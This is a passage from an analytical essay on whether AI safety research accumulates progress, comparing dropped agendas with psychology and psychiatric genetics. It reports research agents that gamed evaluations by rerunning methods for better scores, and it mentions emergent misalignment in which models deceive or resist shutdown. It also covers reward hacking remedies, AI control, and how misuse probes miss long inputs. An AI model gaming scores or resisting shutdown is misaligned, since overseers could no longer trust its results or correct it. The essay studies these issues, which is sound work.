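SAEs illustrate both points. Their hard core is the idea that a model's activations are sums of a few meaningful directions. One early problem was shrinkage, in which the penalty on latents makes their values too low. In the earlier toy example, with λ = 0.1, the loss is lower when the French latent is 4.95 than when it has the correct value of 5. Researchers fixed this with new designs in 2024, but mostly judged the fixes by reconstruction scores. Google DeepMind's team made a new prediction, that SAE probes would do better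 on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and it failed. By Lakatos's criterion, the programme was degenerating as a way to build better detectors. SAEs have a better record at tracing how a model reaches an answer, and a later method could still vindicate the core idea.

### Theories that fade away

The most pessimistic comparison for AI safety is with the "soft" areas of psychology, such as social, clinical and personality psychology, as Paul Meehl described them in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978). Researchers greet a new theory with enthusiasm and apply it to many topics. Negative and inconsistent results come in, supporters make excuses for them, and eventually people lose interest and move on. Meehl contrasted this with the developed sciences, where a theory usually either becomes part of accepted knowledge or is rejected because of the evidence.

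One of his examples is the "risky shift", the idea that groups make riskier decisions than individuals do. In 1973 Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 papers on it from the 1960s. The papers had set out to explain the effect, but together they cast serious doubt on whether it was real. Cartwright wrote that after ten years of research the "original problem remains unsolved". Another example is "level of aspiration", meaning what people expect or demand of themselves. When Meehl was a student around 1940, psychology journals regularly carried articles on it. By the 1970s, the recent textbooks he checked gave it a couple of sentences or left it out, though nobody had shown that it was wrong. Meehl (1990) repeated the complaint twelve years later.

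Meehl listed 20 reasons why human psychology is hard to study, but he also blamed the way psychologists tested theories. Most theories predicted only that two groups would differ, and psychologists counted a statistically significant difference as support. But two groups of people almost always differ at least slightly, for reasons unrelated to the theory. *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) highlights a consequence Meehl pointed out in 1967, that better data usually make it harder for a theory to pass a test in physics but easier in psychology.

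If the true difference between two groups is a trivial 0.05 standard deviations, a standard test with 100 people in each group has about a 6% chance of finding a significant difference. With 10,000 in each group, the chance is about 94%. A worthless theory that only guesses which group will score higher has an even chance of guessing right, and will then look well supported. But if a physical theory predicts an exact value and is wrong by the same 0.05 standard deviations, the same increase in data raises the chance of exposing its error from about 6% to 94%.

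This distinction is useful for reading AI safety experiments. The early steering papers mostly showed that a vector changed a model's behaviour compared with doing nothing, which is a weak test because almost any sizeable change to the activations will have some effect. AxBench set a harder test by comparing steering with prompting. A strong baseline serves some of the same purpose as an exact prediction in physics, because a method cannot beat it merely by having an effect.

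Meehl noted that an experiment tests a theory together with other assumptions, such as that a questionnaire measures what it should. If the prediction fails, the theory or any of those assumptions could be wrong, so even a good test can leave room for excuses. Google DeepMind's team had the same difficulty explaining why its SAE probes did worse than linear probes.

In *Beyond Statistical Ritual*, Proulx and Morey offer a kinder reading of psychology, suggesting that by the time Meehl wrote, the field was in a crisis typical of maturing sciences. The defence of AI safety as a young field is similar and has the same gap, because a maturing field and a stagnant one can abandon theories at the same rate.

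Meehl named five traditions in soft psychology that he expected to last at least another 50 years, including psychometric assessment (mental testing) and behaviour genetics. His predictions about what would disappear were less reliable, which shows that an expert can be right about a field's general pattern and still misjudge particular theories. He expected attachment theory and dissonance theory, among others, to fade as the risky shift had, but psychologists still study both.

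### Candidate genes

Psychiatric genetics has also abandoned a great deal of work. For years, its researchers relied on candidate-gene studies, in which they chose a gene that seemed biologically relevant, such as one affecting the brain chemical serotonin, and checked whether a variant of it was more common in patients than in healthy people.

The method produced a large literature with few firm results. In 2013, a search for genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 articles, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes, according to the review *The Genetics of Major Depression*. The review lists 26 genes for which other researchers had pooled the available studies. Seven reached the usual threshold of p < 0.05, compared with about 1.3 expected by chance alone (26 × 0.05).

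The effects were small, though, and the studies often had too few participants to detect them. The largest pooled analysis of a well-known variant in the serotonin transporter gene covered 39 studies and 6,836 patients, and found that patients had about 9% higher odds of carrying the variant. A smaller analysis of the same variant, with 941 patients, had only about a 12% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. With samples this small, researchers will miss most real effects, and their positive results are more likely to be flukes.

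Border and colleagues later ran a much larger test of 18 of the most-studied candidate genes for depression and found little evidence that any of them mattered, as *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* reports.

By then many researchers had already moved to genome-wide association studies, which check common variants across almost the whole genome without choosing a gene in advance. Checking a million variants at p < 0.05 would give about 50,000 false positives, so geneticists require p < 0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸. Very few effects pass this threshold in a small sample. Tansey, Owen and O'Donovan (2014), in *Schizophrenia Genetics*, credit the field's progress partly to international groups that made much larger samples possible by agreeing to share their raw data.

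The schizophrenia results show what happened as samples grew. A locus is a place in the genome. The figures come from *Genetic Variants from Large Cohorts and Familial Studies Implicate Common Mechanisms*, *Recent genetic findings in schizophrenia and their therapeutic relevance* and *Mood Stabilizers in Psychiatric Disorders*.

| Date | Patients | Comparison group | Loci linked to schizophrenia |
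|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 479 | 2,937 | 3, by a looser standard |
| 2013 | about 21,000 | about 38,000 | 22 |
| 2014 | 36,989 | 113,075 | 108 |
| By 2026 | 76,755 | 243,649 | 287 |

Between 2013 and 2014, the number of patients rose by about 75% and the number of loci rose nearly fivefold. After that, doubling the number of patients yielded more than two and a half times as many loci. Researchers could now expect a larger study to find more loci, which is close to what Kuhn meant by puzzles that a capable researcher can count on solving.

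The new method also showed why the old one had failed. Researchers now estimate that more than 8,000 variants contribute independently to schizophrenia, so a single gene's effect is usually too small to detect in a study of a few hundred patients. *The daunting polygenicity of mental illness* argues that researchers should not follow up a gene without strong statistical evidence, however biologically plausible the gene seems.

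The move from candidate-gene studies to genome-wide studies was uneven. A database of candidate-gene studies of schizophrenia contains more than 1,700 studies of 1,008 genes, and researchers were still publishing about 100 new ones a year when *The schizophrenia genetics knowledgebase* updated the record to 2017. Researchers can keep pursuing an agenda despite the evidence against it. In depression research, *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression* reported in 2015 that genome-wide studies had quickly replaced candidate-gene studies but had not clearly identified any variants either. Anyone judging by depression alone at that point could have concluded that the new method had failed too. By 2026, according to *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, genome-wide studies had found dozens to hundreds of loci for depression.

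### Reasons and replacements

Soft psychology and psychiatric genetics both abandoned many ideas, so a count of dropped agendas would not tell them apart. They differ in why researchers stopped and what they did next. Psychologists drifted away from the risky shift after ambiguous results, then moved to new topics and tested them in much the same way. Changing topics did not make the next theory less likely to fade. Geneticists had failed replications and, eventually, a large test as evidence against candidate genes. They replaced candidate-gene studies with a method that corrected their main fault and produced more findings as the data grew.

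Premise 2 is therefore wrong as stated, because a maturing field can drop many agendas. A better version is that a steadily maturing field mostly drops agendas for reasons other people can check, and replaces them with work that achieves more. This version is harder to apply because it requires knowing the details of each case, but it no longer depends on how finely someone divides the list of agendas.

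AI safety researchers have dropped some agendas for better-documented reasons than others. Google DeepMind's move away from SAEs and the lower expectations for steering are closer to the candidate-gene case, because researchers published comparisons that others could examine or repeat. MIRI's private research programme is closer to Meehl's examples, because outsiders learned mainly that its leaders had lost hope. The work on side-effect penalties is also closer to Meehl's examples, because it faded without being refuted. Eliciting latent knowledge falls in between, because the Alignment Research Center published its counterexamples, but they are decisive only for people who accept the center's worst-case standard.

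The replacements in AI safety look less like those in genetics. Google DeepMind's interpretability team replaced much of its SAE work with simpler methods, some of them older than SAEs. That is sensible if the simpler methods work better, but so far it has produced nothing like the growing list of loci in genetics. Geneticists could recruit more patients and count the loci they found. AI safety has no equivalent resource that reliably produces more findings, and its most promising measures have sometimes turned out to measure the wrong thing, as reconstruction scores did.

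## When switching early is the right policy, and how much turnover proves

Whether quick turnover is a sensible way to explore depends on how soon researchers can tell that an idea is good and how much they lose by starting again. A small model makes both conditions explicit, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured them for AI safety.

### A model of when to give up

Suppose 10% of new agendas are fruitful, and a fruitful one produces a clear result in half of all years. The other 90% are barren and never produce one. If a team works on an agenda for a year and gets nothing, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the agenda is fruitful after all:

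(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 5.3%

The numerator is the chance that the agenda is fruitful but had an empty year. The denominator adds the chance that it is barren, in which case every year is empty. A fresh agenda has a 10% chance of being fruitful, almost twice the current agenda's chance. If the team loses nothing by switching, it should switch.

Now suppose good ideas are slow, and a fruitful agenda produces a result in only one year in ten. After three empty years the chance is

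(0.1 × 0.9³) / (0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9) = 0.0729 / 0.9729 ≈ 7.5%

The team has learned very little from three years without a result. Switching would raise its chance of a result in the coming year from 0.75% to 1%.

Switching is never quite free, because researchers have to learn a new literature and new tools. Let S be the chance that an agenda produces a result before the team gives up on it, L the average number of years the team spends on it, and c the years of retraining after each failure. If fresh agendas never run out, the average wait for a first result is

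(L + c(1 − S)) / S

For a team that leaves after two empty years in the fast case, S = 0.1 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.075 and L = 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. With a year of retraining, the wait is (1.95 + 0.925) / 0.075 ≈ 38 years. The table gives the wait for other policies.

| Empty years before leaving | Fast results, free switching | Fast results, one year to retrain | Slow results, free switching | Slow results, one year to retrain |
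|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 39 | 100 | 199 |
| 2 | 26 | 38 | 105 | 156 |
| 3 | 33 | 43 | 110 | 146 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 115 | 143 |
| 5 | 48 | 58 | 120 | 143 |

These waits are for a single team, so a field with many teams would see results much sooner. Leaving after one year is clearly right only when good ideas can be recognized quickly and starting over takes little time. When results are slow and retraining takes a year, a team that leaves after one year waits about 40% longer than one that stays for four.

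Activation steering was close to the fast case, since researchers could make a vector in minutes and compare it with a prompt the same day. MIRI's agent foundations work was closer to the slow case. In the slow model, ten years without a result lower the chance that an agenda is fruitful to 3.7%. If fruitful agendas show a result only one year in thirty, the chance after ten such years is still 7.3%. MIRI's leaders could not observe which rate applied to them, and their researchers had produced some results in their own ten years.

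The model also treats a lack of results as the only evidence against a method. A failed experiment is usually more informative. If a fruitful method would pass a test 80% of the time and a fruitless one 10%, a single failure lowers the chance that the method is fruitful from 10% to 2.4%. Google DeepMind's failed experiments therefore gave it a better reason to leave sparse autoencoders than a team has after a year without results.

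### Why some people should stay

A field can let some researchers switch while others stay. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) asked how a community should divide its researchers between rival theories or methods. He imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between the phlogiston theory of burning and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. An experiment shifts the balance of evidence from 51–49 for the old theory to 51–49 against it. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch at once. Each is being reasonable, but Kitcher calls the community badly run, because with evidence this close it would do better to have people working on both theories.

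His main example is a molecule whose structure everyone wants to know. Chemists can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Each chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all choose X-rays, and if only model-building works they never find the answer. With N researchers, n of them on the better method, the chance that the community succeeds is

p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

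Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each method would succeed with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods cannot both succeed. The best split puts

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k

people on the better method. With 20 researchers, p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.1, that is about 13.5. A split of 13 and 7 succeeds 59% of the time, compared with 52% if all 20 use the better method. With only five researchers the formula gives a number above five, so all of them should use the better method. Diversity pays only once a field has enough people.

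Kitcher argues that the desire for a prize can lead some researchers to choose the worse method. If everyone on a successful method has an equal chance of the credit, a researcher may do better with a large share of the neglected method's poor odds than with a small share of the crowded method's good odds. In the example with 20 researchers, prize-seekers settle with 18 on the better method and 2 on the worse one. The community then succeeds 56% of the time, which is worse than under the best split but better than if everyone had simply picked the better method.

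This arrangement can break down if a method needs a critical mass. In Kitcher's alternative formula, returns grow slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If a method needs 20 people to reach its full potential, two people achieve 2.8% of it and ten achieve half. Someone who switches from the popular method on their own gains nothing, so nobody leaves. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once.

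In Kitcher's model, researchers know how promising each method is and agree on what would count as an answer. AI safety researchers often disagree about both, and Kitcher's conclusions do not reliably hold in models where scientists have several standards.

### When sharing results does harm

Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, models scientists who have to learn by experiment how good each method is. Only people who use a method produce evidence about it, so once everyone has dropped it, nobody can discover whether dropping it was a mistake.

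Sharing early results can lead researchers to abandon a better method. Suppose two researchers know that an old method works 50% of the time. A new one works 60% of the time, but they have only a weak belief that it works 55% of the time, as if they had seen 11 successes in 20 trials. Each runs ten trials of the new method. One gets three successes and the other five. If they keep their results to themselves, the first has seen 14 successes in 30 (47%) and goes back to the old method. The second has seen 16 in 30 (53%) and carries on, and more trials will probably show that the new method is better. If they share their results, both have seen 19 in 40 (47.5%), and both give up on the new method.

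Zollman simulated communities of scientists and found that those who saw only some of each other's results were more likely to settle on the better method than those who saw everyone's. Stubborn beliefs had a similar effect, because stubborn scientists kept testing a method after a bad run. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they never reached agreement, so a diversity of methods helps only if it is temporary. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that habits, noisy communication and sparse networks help groups partly by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer.

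Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a specialist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, because his stain did not show them well. Few people pursued the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until the late 1970s, and the two researchers who established it won a Nobel Prize in 2005. On Zollman's reading, Palmer's study was too widely read and too convincing. Later work on the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study suggests that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial idea, which would make ulcers a poor example of too much communication.

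The simulations are also fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2022) shows that the benefit of sharing less depends on the model's parameters. It appears mainly when learning is hard because the two methods are nearly equal, the experiments are small or there are few scientists. With larger experiments or clearer differences between the methods, a bad run seldom misleads anyone for long, and sharing everything does little harm. These models don't justify telling researchers to publish less.

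### A small field with few funders

AI safety researchers are few, many read the same forums, and a handful of employers and funders pay a large share of them. The risk that they will abandon an agenda together too quickly is therefore worth taking seriously, but it varies widely between agendas.

The value of further testing looks low for activation steering, because prompting beat difference-in-means vectors so clearly on AxBench that more trials were unlikely to reverse the ranking. Researchers did not collectively abandon sparse autoencoders when Google DeepMind cut back its own work on them.

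Theoretical agendas are more exposed, because progress is hard to measure and people rely more on the judgement of a few respected figures. When MIRI's leaders lost hope in agent foundations, the researchers who left found relatively little money elsewhere. Funders may have reached the same view independently. But a field with two or three large funders has few chances for someone to disagree, and a funder that gives up on an agenda in effect decides for everyone it pays. A funder could reduce this risk cheaply by keeping a few people on an agenda it doubts, if a few people are enough to make progress.

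The first agendas to disappear from the Shallow Reviews averaged between two and three people each, by the reviews' own estimates. If those agendas needed close to the critical mass in Kitcher's second formula, a year without results was almost no evidence against them, because two people would probably have produced nothing even on a fruitful idea. It would then make sense to fund fewer agendas and give each one enough people. If instead the first few people make the most difference, the field should spread its researchers across many agendas and expect many small failures. Nobody knows which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

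### When AI agents make trials cheap

AI agents that do research make it easier to try an approach and to switch to another. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on the weak-to-strong problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

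The agents shared their findings on a forum. When they began without assigned directions, they quickly settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though still almost three times as much as the people had. When the researchers gave each agent a different starting point, even a vague one, the agents kept exploring. The early convergence resembles Zollman's problem, but it probably has an additional cause, because nine copies of one model share the same habits, whereas human scientists start with different beliefs.

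*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) complicates the lesson. In the study, teams of five agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. They proposed 1,601 methods, each of which got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, while human researchers were paid $150 an hour. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the people tackled, although the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

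In this study, different starting points did not keep the agents' methods varied. On jailbreaks, some teams began with five different human ideas, one per agent. Their methods were more varied at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, every kind of team had a diversity score near 0.4 bits, about the score if 92% of ideas came from one family of methods and 8% from another. The agents followed whatever the research literature favoured. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

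Sharing results didn't seem to hurt either. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in the sycophancy experiment, the share of the safety gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each condition only once, and repeated runs differ by more than this drop, so it is a hint at most. The two studies may disagree because known methods already worked fairly well on the August problems, which left less to gain from unusual ideas.

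Early switching is nearly always right for agendas that agents can test like this. A trial takes half an hour, an agent needs no retraining, and returning to an abandoned idea is easy, so dropping one too soon does less damage. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that a large number of ideas may make up for a lack of "research taste", and that evaluation may become the bottleneck.

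Evaluation becomes less reliable when trials are easy to run. The simple model assumed that bad ideas never produce a result, but with hundreds of trials some will succeed by luck. If 10% of ideas are good and pass a test half the time, while bad ones pass 5% of the time, only 53% of the ideas that pass are good. The agents sometimes exploited this. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of them an agent had rerun the same method to try for a better score.

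A good score may also reflect fit to the benchmark more than progress on the problem. When one team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but made the model worse on one unseen benchmark and barely better on another. The August teams did better by optimising several benchmarks at once, and their best methods also worked on larger models. The April study's method, however, produced no significant gain when the researchers moved it from its original setting to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

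Chen and colleagues studied only problems with usable benchmarks, and they name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a problem that is harder to supervise. Trials on such problems are still slow and expensive, so there is still reason to be patient with them. If agents take over the measurable problems, people may increasingly be left with agendas that are unwise to abandon quickly.

### How much turnover proves

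Turnover is evidence about a field's health only if a healthy field and a failing one would produce different amounts of it. Bayes' rule in its odds form makes this precise:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more likely failure seemed than healthy exploration before anyone looked at the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the field is failing, divided by its probability if the field is exploring well, and a ratio near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged.

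The switching model gives a rough idea of how often a healthy field would drop agendas. Teams that follow the best policy in the table drop about 95% of their agendas each year if results are fast and switching requires no retraining, 47% if results are fast and retraining takes a year, and 24% if results are slow and retraining takes a year. The exit rate measured from the Shallow Reviews was about 21%. The comparison is loose because agendas that change hands count as surviving and successful agendas stay on the list. Still, the measured rate is no higher than one would expect from sensible exploration. A failing field could produce the same rate, since the psychologists Meehl described also dropped theories constantly.

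The table illustrates this calculation with guessed numbers, not estimates for AI safety. Each row starts from even odds and uses only that row's evidence.

| Evidence | Probability if exploring well | Probability if failing | Likelihood ratio | Resulting chance that the field is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a fifth of agendas exit each year | 60% | 70% | 1.17 | 54% |
| Later work uses little of what they left | 30% | 85% | 2.83 | 74% |
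| Later work uses much of what they left | 70% | 15% | 0.21 | 18% |

Learning the exit rate raises the chance of failure from 50% to 54%. Learning whether the dropped results were reused changes it much more, in either direction. If turnover and reuse are independent given the field's health, their likelihood ratios multiply. High turnover with little reuse then gives odds of failure of 1.17 × 2.83 ≈ 3.3, or a 77% chance, while high turnover with much reuse gives a 20% chance.

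A critic could reject the guesses in the top row and assume that only 20% of healthy fields would lose a fifth of their agendas each year. The ratio would then be 70/20 = 3.5, and turnover alone would imply a 78% chance of failure. But the critic needs a reason to think healthy fields are that stable. Psychiatric genetics is a counterexample, since it abandoned most of its candidate genes on the way to better results.

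Ten years of turnover at the same rate would be little more evidence than one year, because the same causes operate every year. If AI safety researchers drop agendas often because experiments are quick, they will do so next year too. Raising the ratio of 1.17 to the tenth power gives about 4.7, which would look like fairly strong evidence of failure, but that calculation treats each year as separate evidence.

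## What the dropped agendas left behind

Premise 3 is that later work uses little of what the dropped agendas left behind. Several people who work on AI safety have said something similar, though they mean different things by it.

### The case that little accumulates

The first Shallow Review, in 2023, said that alignment research had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that little prevented gains from being lost. It complained that researchers had no common knowledge of what others were working on, what others had abandoned and why, or which projects had only changed their names. One compiler wrote that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. At the 21% yearly exit rate calculated earlier, about 31% of agendas (0.79⁵) would survive five years, so he was exaggerating a little unless agendas ended faster before 2023.

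This complaint is about the field's memory, which the reviews have since partly repaired. Anyone can now look up an agenda, see its recent papers and check whether it is in the Graveyard. But the compilers seldom record why an agenda ended, which is what a researcher would most need to know before trying something similar.

Nate Soares of MIRI had a different complaint: alignment researchers do not "stack". If they did, four times as many skilled people would finish the job in about a quarter of the time, but in his experience each capable newcomer sets off in a new direction. He saw no synergy between Eliezer Yudkowsky's programme and Paul Christiano's, and thought that adding John Wentworth, who studies the theory of abstraction, did not really speed up either of them. He thought assistants and good administration might make one research leader twice as fast. In the extreme case he described,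 every leader's approach would work after 30 years of study, so recruiting more leaders would not bring a solution any sooner.

Soares admitted that real approaches differ in length. If each approach takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, the expected wait for the first success among n approaches is 10 + 40/(n + 1) years, which is 30 years for one approach, 18 for four and 12 for nineteen. Separate efforts therefore shorten the expected wait, but they can never bring it below ten years. Four people whose work combined perfectly would finish a 30-year approach in seven and a half years.

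Others disputed the facts, replying that mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight each had several groups, which suggested that people there could build on one another's work. They added that if someone had promoted a direction for years without persuading anybody to join, the direction might be unproductive. Another person partly blamed habit, because academic reviewers force authors to build on earlier work, while readers of the alignment forums reward people for inventing their own formalism.

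Soares thought the pattern was healthy and normal for a young field, where later generations follow the pioneers who found something. His complaint is about speed, so it gives premise 3 little support unless those later generations never arrive.

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) makes the harshest version of the case. He compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, gets some small but tangible results, feels that he is making progress and keeps his funding. If this happens across a field, Wentworth argues, most people end up on problems that yield results quickly, whether or not those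 problems matter.

The model plausibly assumes that funders and researchers can see output more easily than importance, and that the central problems yield little output at first. But Wentworth accepts that the tractable problems could turn out to be the right ones, so the model doesn't show that the field has gone wrong. He assumes that it has and refers readers to arguments elsewhere. He also thinks that many newcomers glimpse a hard problem, see no way in, turn back to an easier one within seconds and justify the choice afterwards. Since he expects them to find a justification whatever they are doing, no defence they offer could count as evidence against his view.

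Leo Gao replied that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a field can progress quickly anyway. Critics of neural networks used to say that bigger networks only looked more intelligent. This was reasonable at the time, but progress on a hard problem doesn't always look like direct work on it. Wentworth answered that in alignment the most popular work is the poor work. Gao said this had also been true of AI research in general, where an important paper on how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed at first. Wentworth then conceded that interpretability might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

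Some replies disputed the example, arguing that theoretical objections to ELK and debate don't rule out an imperfect mixture of methods that works well enough, so Alice may have given up at the first obstacle. Others said that theorists rarely test their work against reality and can't tell whether their mathematics is making progress. In *The Plan* (2025), an update on his own research, Wentworth says he can check his mathematics of abstraction against ordinary physical systems.

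The record partly fits his description. Arb Research lists 31 outputs for 2025 under agent foundations, natural abstractions, the learning-theoretic agenda and heuristic explanations combined, about 4% of its listings. *PSA*, by two AI safety researchers, similarly says that few people are directly trying to work out how to align superintelligent AI. The two don't work on it either, and they are neutral about whether the small number is a bad thing.

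Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fit Wentworth's streetlight model less well. Reconstruction scores gave researchers steady, visible progress, which the model predicts should keep an agenda alive, but Google DeepMind's team cut back its SAE work. Wentworth could answer that the team moved to tasks that are even easier to measure. Evidence that researchers reuse work from dropped agendas can therefore rebut the claim that nothing accumulates, but not his claim that the field accumulates the wrong things.

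### Tools

Linear probes now run in commercial AI products. In January 2026, János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their research had informed the probes used to monitor for misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their own tests focused on cyberattacks.

The main difficulty was that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. A probe scores every word and then has to combine the scores. If ten words score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 5 in a 20-word request but 0.01 in a 10,000-word document, so a probe that relies on the average will miss the harmful passage. Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but a long harmless document is more likely to contain one high score by accident. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that combine the scores in ways that work better on long inputs. They got the best accuracy for the cost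 by pairing a probe with a language model that reads the text.

Pairing a probe with a second model is cheap because the probe reuses activations the main model has already computed. If the second model costs one cent per request, checking a million requests costs $10,000. If the probe first picks out the 2% that look suspicious, checking only those costs $200, but harmful requests the probe misses never reach the second model.

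Linear probes are older than any of the dropped agendas, so those agendas deserve only part of the credit for them. But the experiment that ended Google DeepMind's push for better SAEs was also evidence for probes, which are simpler.

SAEs also left tools behind. Google DeepMind published a second open collection, Gemma Scope 2, for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, months after it had cut back research on the method. AxBench and the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues both used the first collection to get their unfavourable results. Open tools like these are useful even if their faults are serious, because critics can use them to find those faults.

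### Negative findings

A negative finding contributes to cumulative progress if later researchers start from it. AxBench is the best example, because people who still work on steering now have to explain how their method compares with prompting. In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and others from the AxBench team compared a new way of training steering vectors with prompting. It narrowed the gap substantially but didn't close it. When the task was to keep a concept out of a model's answers, though, their vectors resisted jailbreaks that defeated a prompt. The comparison with prompting had helped them find a task that steering does better than a simple instruction.

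The same people wrote both papers, so this alone is weak evidence that the finding spread. In 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, who were not part of that team, found that SAE latents that respond to a concept in the input often have little effect on the output. After they discarded latents with little effect, their steering results were two to three times better, competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. AxBench had chosen latents by their labels or by how well they detected a concept, which would explain much of its poor result for SAEs.

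Other agendas, such as MIRI's private research programme, ended without leaving anything of this kind. Side-effect penalties have been studied in published work but not decisively tested, so a new researcher would inherit the open questions without knowing which approach to avoid. Most of the 19 agendas that lost their live entries after 2023 were too small for anyone to have traced what became of their results.

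### People

Researchers can also take a method with them when their organization drops an agenda. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, the team's weak-to-strong work lost its computing power and most of its staff, but its experimental design survived. Jan Leike took the problem to Anthropic, where researchers in 2026 scored their AI agents on the scale that the earlier team had defined.

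In another case, Joshua Engels co-led the study that found little benefit from SAE probes across 113 datasets, then worked on the probes for Gemini. He had learned from that study how to compare probes fairly, including on inputs unlike the training data, and that skill was useful whichever kind of probe performed best.

Researchers who change topics don't always take their methods with them. Alex Turner's side-effect penalties, for example, played no part in his later work on steering. His career is better evidence that experienced people stay in the field than that their results accumulate.

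### The five problems of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrates each of its problems with a cleaning robot. The table lists the paper's examples and some of its suggested remedies alongside the main current work.

| Problem | The robot's mistake | Remedies suggested in 2016 | Work in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase to finish sooner | Penalise changes to the surroundings | No heading in the 2025 review |
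| Reward hacking | Covers up a mess so that it no longer sees one | Combine several rewards; set traps that reveal cheating | Inoculation prompting; monitoring of written reasoning |
| Scalable oversight | Throws out things people want to keep, because it can't ask about each one | Learn to predict people's judgements from a few examples | Debate; weak-to-strong training |
| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Explore in simulation, or where mistakes do little harm | No heading; the nearest is safety in reinforcement learning |
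| Distributional shift | Applies office habits on a factory floor | Notice unfamiliar inputs and act cautiously | Research on emergent misalignment; tests of probes on unfamiliar inputs |

Scalable oversight shows the clearest link between an old idea and a current method. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested in 2016 that an agent could see its true reward in only a small share of cases and learn to predict the rest. A year later, Christiano and others trained agents in games and simulated robots this way, with people comparing short clips of behaviour. Chatbot developers now have people compare answers instead of clips, and train a reward model to predict their preferences. Researchers have since moved on to cases where people can't judge the answers at all. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that basic methods for this had worked better than he expected, although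 people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped.

Reward hacking still happens, but the remedies have changed a great deal. In inoculation prompting, developers give the model an instruction during training that permits the shortcut. A model that takes the shortcut is then following its instructions, so it is less likely to learn that it is a system that cheats, and the habit is less likely to spread. The method wouldn't have made sense for the robot of 2016, which followed a reward and could not read instructions. Google DeepMind's 2025 work on reward hacking included MONA, a method that trains an agent to optimize only its next step and relies on an overseer to judge whether that step is good in the long run. The agent then has no incentive to carry out a cheating plan that is rewarded only several steps later.

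The most active new line of research on distributional shift is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow antisocial task may begin to deceive people or resist shutdown without being trained to do either. Arb Research lists 17 outputs on this for 2025. The Gemini probes that failed on long documents are a more ordinary case of the 2016 distributional shift problem.

Methods have changed faster than problems. Three of the five problems are still actively researched under recognisable names, mostly with methods that didn't exist in 2016.

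Negative side effects are the obvious counterexample to the claim that dropped agendas continue under new names. When researchers lost interest in penalties for side effects, they also stopped treating the problem as a research topic, though nobody had solved it. AI control doesn't cover it, because control research tests whether safeguards hold against a model that is trying to do harm, and a robot that breaks a vase while doing its job intends none. If the label were broad enough to include such accidents, no problem could ever count as dropped, and the claim of continuity would be empty. Safe exploration is a milder case. Developers do let agents practise in isolated test environments, much as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" advised in 2016, but they do it as routine engineering.

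Linear probes are an exception because the method lasted while the problems it was used on changed. Researchers have used probes to look for latent knowledge, check sparse autoencoders and catch misuse.

The fact that researchers keep working on the same problems is also only modest evidence against premise 3. Researchers can work on a problem for ten years because nobody has solved it, and Meehl's psychologists also kept returning to the same human behaviour with new theories. The reward models behind chatbots are stronger evidence because a suggestion from 2016 became a working method, and later researchers started from its known weakness.

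### Convergence and fragmentation since 2025

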